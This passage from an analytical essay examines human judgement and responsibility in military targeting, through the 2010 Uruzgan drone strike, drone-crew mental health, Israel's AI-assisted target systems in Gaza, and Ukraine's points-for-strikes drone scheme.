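A dozen American special forces soldiers and about 30 Afghan troops had landed near Khod before dawn to look for a Taliban bomb factory. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed vehicles driving in the dark. According to Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, the controller judged the vehicles in the opening moments of the transcript. He told the gunship that they were "bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". Only their presence in the area connected the vehicles to the radio traffic.

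The captain could order a strike in self-defence if the vehicles showed "hostile intent", which the American rules of engagement defined as a threat of imminent force. Since 2005 the rules had specified that "imminent" did not necessarily mean "immediate". The gunship's crew could not make out any weapons, so the controller sent for the Predator, which had a better camera.

The Predator crew spent hours looking for rifles and took almost everything they saw as confirmation. When they couldn't find weapons, the pilot said the men were hiding them in their clothes. When the passengers got out to pray at sunrise, a crew member said this was what the Taliban do. The screeners were more cautious, but they too reported weapons that turned out not to exist.

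At 5:37 the screeners reported at least one child. The sensor operator swore and demanded a still image. The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to call children but not a rifle, then told the controller about two "possible" children. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a minute-by-minute account by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, notes that the word "possible" does not appear in the chat messages that a sergeant later read out to McHale's team.

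Two hours later the subject came up again, and the controller asked whether they were talking about teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve. The crew and the screeners settled on "adolescents", and the controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The chief screener told McHale that she had used "adolescent" for children who looked between 7 and 13, but the controller took it to mean "someone that is 15 years old, a young adult". Her warning reached Khod as a description of someone old enough to fight.

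Shortly before seven, two F-15 jets flew over the vehicles, which then turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were leaving or trying to flank his position. At 7:10 the chief screener wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, then added that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking". The intelligence coordinator answered that the jets had spooked them. The pilot did not pass on the screener's assessment. He told investigators that continuing to treat the vehicles as a possible flanking force was "the most conservative call" because it kept the troops safe, but one of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had always taken "conservative" to mean holding fire.

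### The people who could have stopped it

The officer who ran the Kandahar command post overnight had been in the job for three weeks. He watched the video, acknowledged reports and woke nobody. His replacement, who came on shift at 7:35, was unsure that a strike would be allowed and fetched a military lawyer. The lawyer saw no hostile act or hostile intent in the video. He was also worried about the children, because the picture was so poor that anyone the screeners could identify as a child must be quite young. He advised a show of force. The staff agreed on a similar plan, to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

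Meanwhile, a colonel at Bagram had called to press for a strike. He believed the vehicles were still closing in on Khod. He had not looked at a map and had missed the icon on the video that showed their direction.

The captain at Khod knew nothing about the plan to stop the vehicles. His satellite radio was probably off to save the batteries. To reach him, Kandahar would have had to send a chat message to the Predator crew in Nevada, who would radio the controller in Khod, who would ask the captain to switch on his satellite phone. The captain testified that he told Kandahar he was about to strike. The officer on duty there testified that he would have stopped the strike if he had heard this. McHale's team could not settle the question because the message transcripts available to them ended at 6:50.

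The Kiowas fired at about 8:45. The vehicles had been about five and a half kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw them, and by one investigator's measurement they were now fifteen kilometres away. The helicopter crews thought they were rescuing soldiers from a firefight. The captain had asked for aircraft only as a precaution, but that detail was lost as the request passed between headquarters.

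The helicopters stopped firing when one of their crews spotted brightly coloured clothes. The Predator crew in Nevada joked about first aid as they watched survivors help the wounded. About half an hour after the strike, they too noticed people in bright clothes, and the intelligence coordinator said, "Women and children," according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. American forces counted 15 or 16 dead and 12 wounded, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four. The passengers were shopkeepers, students, people who needed a doctor and families visiting relatives. They had travelled together partly because they feared the Taliban.

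### Findings and discipline

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gave the official death toll as "up to 23". McHale found that the drone crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force and the command posts had failed to analyse the situation for the captain. He credited the captain with "tactical patience". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reported that the command posts took 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report the deaths, although the Predator's video showed women and children.

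General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, some of them at brigade and battalion level, and admonished two junior ones. Such a reprimand usually ends a career. McChrystal also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew. Nobody faced a court-martial, and McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. The US paid about $4,800 to the family of each person killed.

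McChrystal gave the heavier penalties to senior officers who had run their headquarters badly, so this is not a clear case of a moral crumple zone. McHale also cleared the chief screener and rejected a suggestion from the Army's special operations command that contractors might avoid giving a firm judgement for fear of liability.

Holder blames the way the crew understood their task. The controller wanted evidence that would make a strike permissible, so the crew looked for that evidence, and nobody asked them to find out who was in the vehicles. This fits the transcript well and explains how people could talk about "short dudes" for hours without concluding that they were looking at children. But legal reasoning alone can't explain the mistake, since the lawyer at Kandahar was thinking about the same rules and decided against a strike. He had just walked in, whereas the crew had spent the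 night searching for an enemy on behalf of soldiers whose voices they could hear. Holder acknowledges that a single case cannot show how common this is.

The camera, too, was only partly to blame, because the crew, the lawyer and the screeners read the same blurred picture differently. By the philosophers' and campaigners' accounts of control, the captain acted deliberately and was answerable for the result, but he lacked the information that would have made the decision his own, even though other people had much of it.

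Better training did not end such mistakes. In April 2011, another crew at Creech killed American troops while trying to help Marines in a firefight (Los Angeles Times, *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*). After a strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed three men and seven children, the inspector general of the Department of the Air Force (2021) interviewed 29 people and again found confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication.

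### Exhaustion, distress and post-traumatic stress

The Uruzgan documents record what the crew said, but not how they were doing a year later. The main sources for that are US Air Force surveys and medical records.

In 2014 Wayne Chappelle, an Air Force psychologist, and his colleagues published a survey of 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew members, about half of those they had approached. About 11 per cent reported high levels of distress, and fewer than 2 per cent reported high levels of symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The crews named low staffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress. A companion paper, on a nearly identical sample of 1,084, reported that 4.3 per cent met the diagnostic criteria for PTSD, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment.

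Medical records had shown a rate below 1 per cent among drone operators. The gap suggests that many operators with symptoms do not seek help, which is unsurprising because a diagnosis can stop a pilot from flying. Even an anonymous survey may miss people who have left the service or don't want to answer.

The most useful comparison is a 2013 study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who used American military health records to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had more mental-health diagnoses and counselling, about 25 cases a year per 1,000 pilots compared with 16. But after adjusting for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier problems, the difference was small and could have been chance. Drone pilots' mental health seems to have been about as poor as that of other military pilots.

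A more recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, reports levels of PTSD among drone operators comparable to those among certain combat troops, and in some cases higher. One study it cites found that 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. That figure is hard to compare with Chappelle's because it counts new cases over two years, while his survey counted people with symptoms at one time. The Air Force figures don't support the review's claim that levels are sometimes higher than among combat troops, though they cover a different service and an earlier period.

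Drone crews work nights, rotate shifts and go home to their families in between, all of which could wear them down even if they never killed anyone. In 2011 the Air Force was giving drone pilots 44 hours of cockpit training before sending them to a squadron, compared with at least 200 for pilots of traditional warplanes, and its vice chief of staff called staffing the drones its "No. 1 manning problem". Crews of the Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, work similar hours but never fire. In an Air Force survey that became public in December 2011, 48 per cent of Global Hawk sensor operators reported high operational stress, compared with 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots. The comparison is rough because it compares sensor operators with pilots, but it suggests that the schedule accounts for much of the general stress.

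PTSD and guilt may have causes other than long hours. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* reports that, among military personnel in general, killing predicted PTSD, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems even after researchers controlled for general exposure to combat. If the same is true of drone crews, hiring more people would relieve most of the exhaustion but leave a smaller group with injuries that a better rota wouldn't help. Hiring might also spread the killing among more people. To test this, researchers would have to record each crew member's hours, the strikes they carried out and what they saw on screen afterwards.

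Moral injury is harder to count than PTSD, partly because people can be exposed to a moral violation without lasting harm. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* cites a population survey of 1,232 veterans, health workers and first responders in which 47 per cent reported exposure to a potentially morally injurious event. A high rate of exposure among drone crews would therefore not by itself set them apart from nurses or paramedics. The Air Force surveys measured distress and PTSD, so they could miss someone who has only a few symptoms of either but cannot forgive himself for a strike.

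### Does distance protect the operator?

In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, argued that the interface of a remote weapon can act as a "moral buffer", because physical distance and a tidy display make it easier to kill without feeling the gravity of the act. Automation adds to this buffer because the operator can come to feel that the computer is responsible. The "marionette" thesis about drone operators builds on this worry. According to Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, an article in the military news outlet Task & Purpose, early thinking about autonomous warfare also held that distance might spare troops moral damage.

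Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, told Campbell about a "paradox of distance", in which an operator may be thousands of miles from the people on the screen and still get to know them well. Kirkpatrick imagines an operator who watches a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children football in the evening, and who later takes part in a strike that kills him. A bomber pilot who passes over a target in seconds sees none of this. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of Israeli drone operators, also describes them as physically far from combat but psychologically on the battlefield, and suggests that this gap could make them feel helpless.

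Uruzgan fits neither account neatly. The Predator crew watched people pray and repair a car, and the screeners told them that a man had helped a child into the back of another car. Such ordinary details are supposed to make a target seem human. But the crew took the prayer as proof of guilt, doubted that there was a child, and reported what looked like a scuffle in the pickup as a possible use of human shields. Watching someone for hours creates intimacy only if the watcher is open to being wrong about the person. The crew's jokes and their wish for a "sweet target" look more like Cummings's buffer, but soldiers who fight at close range also talk this way, and hatred or fear could produce the same words without a screen.

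The two ideas are compatible because they mostly concern different moments. A buffer would make it easier to fire, while the paradox concerns what the operator lives with afterwards, when the camera stays on the bodies. The Uruzgan crew stopped joking within half an hour. If distance makes killing easier but does little to ease the memory of it, remote crews could be quicker to fire and no better protected than other pilots. Otto and Webber's figures are consistent with remote crews being no better protected, but neither they nor the surveys tested whether those crews are quicker to fire.

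### Responsibility without control

In the same September 2026 interview, Kirkpatrick suggested that moral injury could come "from too little agency or from nominal responsibility without genuine control". The concern is that AI could speed up decisions and leave soldiers answerable for actions they felt they had little power over.

The captain at Khod fits this description only in part. He could refuse to strike, and for hours he did, but other people controlled what he knew. The chief screener, by contrast, had doubts about the threat but no authority to act on them, and she was surprised when she later learned about the attack. She told McHale that it wasn't her job to second-guess commanders. This sounds like powerlessness, the first of Seeman's kinds of alienation, or perhaps like relief that the decision was someone else's. We cannot tell which from a few answers to an investigating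 general, especially since she had good reason to describe her role as small.

If software took over the screeners' work, more officers would be in the captain's position, making decisions based on assessments they can't check. It is unclear whether this would cause moral injury in more people. It could make an officer's guilt worse, because he ordered something he did not understand, or soften it by giving him something else to blame. Laboratory experiments on the sense of agency are relevant to the second possibility. Braun (2026), in *Moral injury in modern warfare*, a reflection on clinical work in military psychiatry, holds that technology and fragmented chains of responsibility change how soldiers experience their responsibility and talk about it, but do not create moral injury from nothing. Braun bases this on theory and experience with patients, and does not compare soldiers who used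 such systems with soldiers who didn't.

Kirkpatrick also cautioned that it is not yet known whether AI increases moral injury at all, and called for more research on how different systems affect the people who operate them. In September 2026, some US Army chaplains in Europe and Africa attended a conference on the moral and spiritual effects of missions that involve AI. Their training covered the dissociation that soldiers may feel when they fly first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles, and the risk that automated systems will leave troops less time to think about the moral consequences of their actions.

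The crew in Uruzgan had three and a half hours and grew more certain over that time, so lack of time was not the problem. A chaplain who wants to help a crew like that would have to ask when the last chance was to say that the vehicles might be carrying families, and whether anyone who could stop the strike would have heard it.

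## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and took some 250 hostages. In the first weeks, software proposed thousands of targets. One Israeli intelligence officer says he spent about 20 seconds on each person he approved, whereas the crew that watched the convoy in Uruzgan had hours to think about a target chosen by people. More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the war's first two months, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters.

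The evidence consists of testimony, nearly all of it anonymous, and official denials. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published the first accounts. *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six officers who had served in the war. Two American newspapers published accounts in December 2024. The New York Times's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, and the Washington Post's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) relied on more than a dozen people. The military has also published its own account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to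 the systems.

### Three programs

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings, tunnels and other fixed sites as targets. Analysts use it to search a store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media data that the army calls "the pool", according to The Washington Post. One of the Gospel's algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to half an hour. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 a day.

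Officers told +972 that Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) reconstructed the probable method from a talk given in February 2023 by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. It believes the talk described either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Engineers give the program data on people whom the army already believes to be militants, and unlabelled data on a much larger population. The program works out what the known militants have in common and looks for the same traits in everyone else. In a book, the unit's commander suggests traits such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses, which civilians fleeing a war also do.

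"Where's Daddy?" tracks people already on a list through their phones and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that does this, but did not confirm further technical details.

All three are decision-support systems. People ordered the strikes and carried them out.

### From a rating to a strike

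In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after an officer had cross-checked the evidence on each man and found out where he lived. Several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would approve it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, tens of thousands of people in all, including junior members it had not been tracking.

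According to sources who spoke to +972, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people flagged by Lavender. They judged 90 per cent correct, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. An officer listened to a recording to confirm that the voice was male, since the armed groups have no women fighters. Someone then added the name to a tracking program. When the program sent an alert, an officer compared the expected number of civilian deaths with that week's limit, and the air force bombed the house, often at night. For junior suspects it used unguided bombs, because guided ones were expensive and scarce.

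Kingsley describes a less uniform process. In one common method, software detected when a phone was near its owner's home address and recorded the calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them. Units varied greatly in how much more they did.

| Disputed point | Officers quoted by +972 | Later newspaper investigations | Israeli military |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Lavender is | A program that rates people | The Washington Post: a program that scores people. Kingsley: a database of phone numbers and addresses | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
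| Check on a junior suspect | Is the voice male? About 20 seconds | Anything from hearing the man discuss his own role in Hamas's military wing to no check beyond the Lavender listing | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an intelligence officer |
| Civilian deaths accepted | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant, with changes over time | Up to 20 in each strike, under an order of 7 October | A separate assessment for every strike |

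Software also supplied the estimate of civilian deaths. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels, and usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023, the army struck the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City, saying that it was targeting a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, and most of the neighbourhood had left, so Kingsley calculates that the formula would have predicted only a handful of people inside. Fifty-two people were sheltering there, and survivors counted at least 42 dead. Even an officer who weighed such a strike conscientiously could therefore rely on an estimate that was far too low.

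### The military's account

In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is completely false that its systems select targets autonomously. According to the IDF, the Gospel suggests objects to an analyst, who must independently examine the basis for the suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that nobody may treat a person as a target merely because Lavender lists them. In an earlier reply to the Guardian, it denied using any artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

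That denial is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 talk, in which an Israeli colonel described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people make the decisions. The army may have stopped using the tool, or it may not count a rating as a prediction until an analyst acts on it. Lavender could also be a database that stores ratings computed by another program. That would explain why the 16 soldiers and officials who described it to Kingsley as a list of numbers and addresses gave an account closer to the military's than to +972's.

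Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the military's and the officers' accounts at least partly consistent. The military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did on a shift. An analyst who listens to a voice for 20 seconds has carried out some examination, even if a brief one. The military told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. But former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. If target files had the same gap, superiors would have had trouble noticing when an officer relied only on Lavender.

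### What "90 per cent accurate" leaves out

The officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. If one in ten was a mistake, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed, though nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked. The sample size was not the problem, since a sample of 300 names, for example, would have a margin of error of only about three and a half percentage points.

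The figure depends on who counts as a Hamas operative. A source who had worked with the data science team was bothered that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. This would teach the program to look for the communication habits of rescue workers. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked the identification of a rescue worker as correct.

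The error rate also depends on the threshold. B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the machine's targets at times included police officers and civil defence staff. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known militants less, so the share of errors should rise. A test at one threshold provides little evidence about accuracy at a lower one, and none of the six officers mentioned a second test.

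### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers have a limited number of minutes to divide among the names they receive:

time per target = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ nominations

A hypothetical target room with 10 reviewers, each working 480 minutes a day, has 4,800 minutes of review time a day. If the software nominates 1,000 people a day, the reviewers can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each. If a commander lowers the threshold and the nominations double, that falls to 2.4 minutes, and if two people must then review every name, each has 1.2 minutes per name. The Post reported that vetting in the real target centre, which had about 300 soldiers working around the clock, took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The hypothetical room would need 625 reviewers to spend five hours on each of the original 1,000 people. The same calculation applies to any system that nominates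 targets, including the Maven Smart System that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

The result is an upper limit, and actual reviews can be far shorter. B. said that he did dozens of 20-second checks a day. Even ninety of them would take only half an hour. He presumably had plenty of other work, but his figures suggest that the check was short because reviewers had only one thing to check, not only because there were too many names. Another officer defended the short checks as policy. He said that for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", and that the army was willing to live with the mistakes. More reviewers would have made little difference unless the army had also given them more to check.

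### Approval without judgement

The voice check could catch one kind of mistake, a woman on the list. But B. said the most common mistake was that the target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a male stranger, whose voice would pass the check. A review adds judgement only if the reviewer might learn something that would change the decision. Here, the officer and the program together would have bombed the phone's new owner just as readily as the old one, so the arrangement fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

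As in the Tornado case, automation bias is not quite the right name for this, because B. had hardly any evidence of his own. The army had not asked him to look for it. Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance as human error unless standing procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without thinking critically about them. If the officers are right about the procedure, the deference was the army's, and training B. to be more sceptical would not have fixed it. (Whether a reviewer who approves targets in this way commits a crime is a separate question of law.)

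Analysts also had incentives to approve targets. Five officers told the New York Times that superiors encouraged many of those looking for targets to propose a certain number each day. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." A source from the army's target-production division, set up in 2019, compared the work to a factory and said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Superiors could count targets each day but had no comparable count of mistakes because, according to 11 officers, the military rarely tried to establish how many civilians a strike had killed. Rejecting a name therefore lowered the count that superiors were watching, while a mistaken approval would probably never have appeared in any report.

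In a statement quoted in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the Israeli military said its goal for the Gospel was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. This is a sensible target for engineers, since a perfect program would agree with a careful analyst, but an analyst who approved every recommendation would also produce a complete match.

### Software or thresholds?

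Kahn and colleagues, writing in May 2026, think the first reports put the emphasis in the wrong place. They call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had similarly told The National in 2024 that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

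The first half of Kahn and colleagues' reading goes further than their source, Dwoskin's article. The article reports reviews of up to five hours, but it also reports that the army cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, that some soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all, and that at times the only check was whether the target was male. Reviews lasting seconds were probably not the rule everywhere, but the article is poor evidence that they didn't happen.

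Even the officers most critical of the software describe how human decisions changed the number of possible strikes. One of them, B., said attacks became really difficult when the limit on civilian deaths for a junior target dropped to five, because the army couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home. Then the limit went up again. These changes could reduce or increase the number of possible strikes without any change in Lavender's ratings. People also issued the 7 October order that loosened the rules, about two weeks before the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists. A senior officer told the New York Times that the leadership had loosened the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake.

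But an army with permissive rules still needs targets. In 2014 and 2021, according to +972's sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value after a few weeks or less. In 2023 it struck much of its vetted list within days and kept bombing. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The slow work of finding targets had unintentionally limited bombing, and the software removed that limit. The thresholds set whom the army was willing to kill and how much harm to others it would accept. The software let the army act on those decisions tens of thousands of times, so both are needed to explain the bombing.

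### "The machine did it coldly"

B. said of the voice checks that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This sounds like a clear example of Seeman's powerlessness, but he then said that it saved a lot of time, which suggests he may not have found the role a burden.

He also said he liked the program because everyone in the room had lost someone on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to the relief that Günther Anders predicted for people who hand their conscience to a computer. His argument has some merit, since a grieving soldier might well choose worse targets than a program would. But the program made only part of the decision. Grieving people still set the threshold, the limit on civilian deaths and the definition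 of a militant, and other officers described the mood in those weeks as vengeful.

It is unclear whether one man felt both superfluous and relieved, because +972 attributes both remarks to B., while Arab News, summarising interviews in the Guardian, attributes them to two people.

The officers who do sound troubled are mostly troubled by the killing, not by their own redundancy. B. said that knowingly killing over 100 civilians to reach one commander "crosses some red line". A soldier told the Post he was stunned that a formula for estimating how many people were in a building from phone signals ignored flat batteries and children without phones. Another officer noticed that the pace of attacks was falling and added about 1,200 names to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". Looking back, he told +972, "it seems like a serious decision I made." Unlike the drone operator described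 as a marionette, he had a great deal of control, and he apparently did not recognize how serious his decision was until later.

Alienation in Marx's sense is easier to find in the history of Unit 8200. Before the war, according to the Post, its leaders cut Arabic specialists, removed several commanders who resisted AI and filled 60 per cent of posts with engineers and technical staff. Analysts who could once take a warning straight to senior commanders found this harder. One former military leader said, "The man was replaced by the machine," but he was explaining why Israel had missed the signs of the 7 October attack, not how officers approved air strikes. Some of these critics may have had an interest in blaming a reorganisation they had opposed.

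The testimony shows relief more clearly than burden, at least during the work. The six officers spoke within six months of the events, and the burden may come later, as it seems to for some drone crews. Relief can also suit the institution. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) borrows the economist Dan Davies's term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that shift human responsibility for outcomes onto technologies or processes. The paper discusses modern targeting in general and offers no new evidence from Gaza, but B.'s stamp of approval would fit its argument well.

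### How far a few witnesses can go

Testimony from six people, if true, can show that something happened but not how often. Hundreds of intelligence officers worked on targets at several bases, and Kingsley found units that insisted on hearing a man talk about his own part in Hamas's military wing before they would mark him as a target. The officers who talked to journalists may have been unusually disturbed by what they had done, or keen to justify it. B. said he came forward partly because he thought the bombing would make Israelis less safe in the long run. An officer who has authorised many deaths also has an obvious reason to say he was only a stamp of approval.

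The witnesses also disagree about dates. Some said the army gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said the tracking programs did not include everyone on the lists until some weeks later. Another, E., said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, much of that bombing came before the blanket approval, and Lavender's part in it was smaller than +972 suggests. The accounts may differ because practices varied between units or because the witnesses remember the timing differently.

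The later investigations strengthen the central claim. Three officers told the New York Times that in some units a Lavender listing was enough confirmation, and the Post's source described checking only that a target was male. All of these sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether some of them spoke to more than one outlet. Their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, as agreement was for the Patriot operators near Karbala.

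The evidence for the claim about how the work affects people is weaker. It consists of a few sentences from perhaps three or four officers, who were not asked directly about alienation. The army's logs could show how long each check took and how often a reviewer rejected a name. Finding out how the reviewers felt would require a survey like those the US Air Force has done of its drone crews, and it would need to include reviewers who never contacted a journalist.

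## Points and drone feeds as ways of directing soldiers in Ukraine

In Gaza, superiors counted the targets that analysts proposed. Ukraine's armed forces award a unit points for hits it can prove on video, and the unit spends them on drones and other equipment. The scheme's official name is Army of Drones Bonus. Soldiers call the points ePoints or *eBaly*, a pun on a Ukrainian swear word.

The points can change what a crew attacks without anyone giving an order, but people still decide what to attack, so the points are neither an autonomous weapon nor a decision-support system. Officers also use drone cameras to supervise soldiers more directly. The evidence on both practices comes from government announcements, reporters' visits and remarks by individual soldiers, most of them drone pilots or their commanders. None of it comes from a survey, and the account of Russian practice comes from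 a Ukrainian press officer.

### From a video to a delivery

In April 2026 a drone from Ukraine's Spartan Brigade flew at a Russian soldier in a field. Its camera showed him throw his hands above his head and start to run before the picture cut out. A surveillance drone then filmed him lying motionless. According to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, published in May 2026, these videos went to the government as a claim for points. A claim goes through five steps:

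1. The crew films the strike, usually with the attack drone's own camera and a second drone that shows the result.
2. The unit uploads the videos to DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to share a picture of the battlefield.
3. Government officials check the videos and credit the unit with points.
4. The unit chooses from more than 800 products on Brave1 Market, a state-run website, and orders from the manufacturer.
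5. The state pays the manufacturer and arranges delivery.

The first three steps come from Shevko (2025), *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, an opinion piece that quotes several soldiers. The other two come from Delo.ua's *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн*, which reports that the state also uses the data to plan its central purchases.

The government began piloting the scheme in August 2024, and by mid-2025 it covered about 90 per cent of Ukraine's drone forces. Equipment came slowly at first, with just over $5 million delivered through the market by August 2025, according to Loughborough University's *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine*. In June 2026, Delo.ua reported that more than 400 units had ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias (about $735 million) in less than a year, including more than 500,000 drones. By August the defence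 ministry put the first year's orders at $1 billion, according to Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026).

### What a price does to a choice

Officials have changed the point values many times. In this table, the values up to June 2025 come from Shevko, those for November 2025 from The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, and the 2026 changes from Laichter.

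| Date | Target or task | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | Killing an infantryman | 3 |
| June 2025 | Killing an infantryman | Up to 12 |
| June 2025 | Killing a drone operator | 3.2 |
| June 2025 | Destroying a tank | 40 |
| November 2025 | Killing a drone operator | 25 |
| November 2025 | Capturing a soldier | 120 |
| April 2026 | Killing a drone operator | Twice the value of an infantryman |
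| December 2026 | Shooting down a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone | Five times the value of a piston-engined Shahed |

The reported dates are not quite consistent. Laichter says the ministry doubled the points for Russian personnel in September 2025, but Shevko had already reported in June that an infantryman was worth up to 12 points, and The Washington Post gave the same figure in 2026. The values are now secret, so the table is only a rough guide.

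A basic attack drone costs 1.3 points, according to Barker (2025), in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*. At 12 points, killing one infantryman therefore pays for nine drones. But a crew also loses drones that miss, and earns nothing for hits it can't prove:

expected points per drone = points for the target × chance of a hit × chance of usable proof

Suppose a crew destroys a tank with one drone in ten, kills an infantryman with four in ten, and gets both videos half the time. Hunting tanks at 40 points each earns an average of 2 points per drone. Hunting infantry at 3 points each earns 0.6, which isn't enough to replace the drone. At 12 points each, it earns 2.4. So when headquarters raises the reward for infantry from 3 points to 12, the crew does better by switching to infantry, even though nobody has told it to stop hunting tanks.

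The need for proof encourages crews to fly where they can film their hits. Rostyslav, who serves in a drone regiment, told Shevko that his unit flies 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, where it cannot confirm hits, so "those missions don't count". If the crew in the example could film only one success in twenty there, hunting tanks would earn it 0.2 points per drone. The General Staff may want those tanks destroyed more than any others, but the point values won't reflect this unless someone raises the reward for distance or accepts weaker proof.

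In a June 2026 news report reproduced by Low (2026), a soldier named Zhluktenko said that steering units towards the General Staff's preferred targets is "the whole point of the system" and called the points "a lifeline for us". A unit is free to ignore the point values, but it may then run short of drones. In mid-2025 many units got only about 20 per cent of their drones through the scheme and the rest from ordinary deliveries and donations, so they could ignore the point values more often than a unit that depended on points.

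### Did the crews change their targets?

When an infantryman was worth 3 points, some drone teams chased armoured vehicles and ignored Russian infantry who were getting dangerously close to Ukrainian positions. Shevko writes that drone commanders argued about this at monthly meetings led by General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, and that one meeting ended with a decision to raise the value to 6. The neglect of infantry is the best evidence that point values influenced which targets crews chose, because nobody wanted this effect.

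The best-known figure is less convincing. In spring 2025, Politico reported that kills doubled in one month after officials raised the points for infantry (reproduced in Low, 2025). But the scheme counts kills that units film and upload. A higher reward gives crews a reason both to kill more infantry and to document kills they wouldn't have bothered to prove before, so the doubling mixes the two effects.

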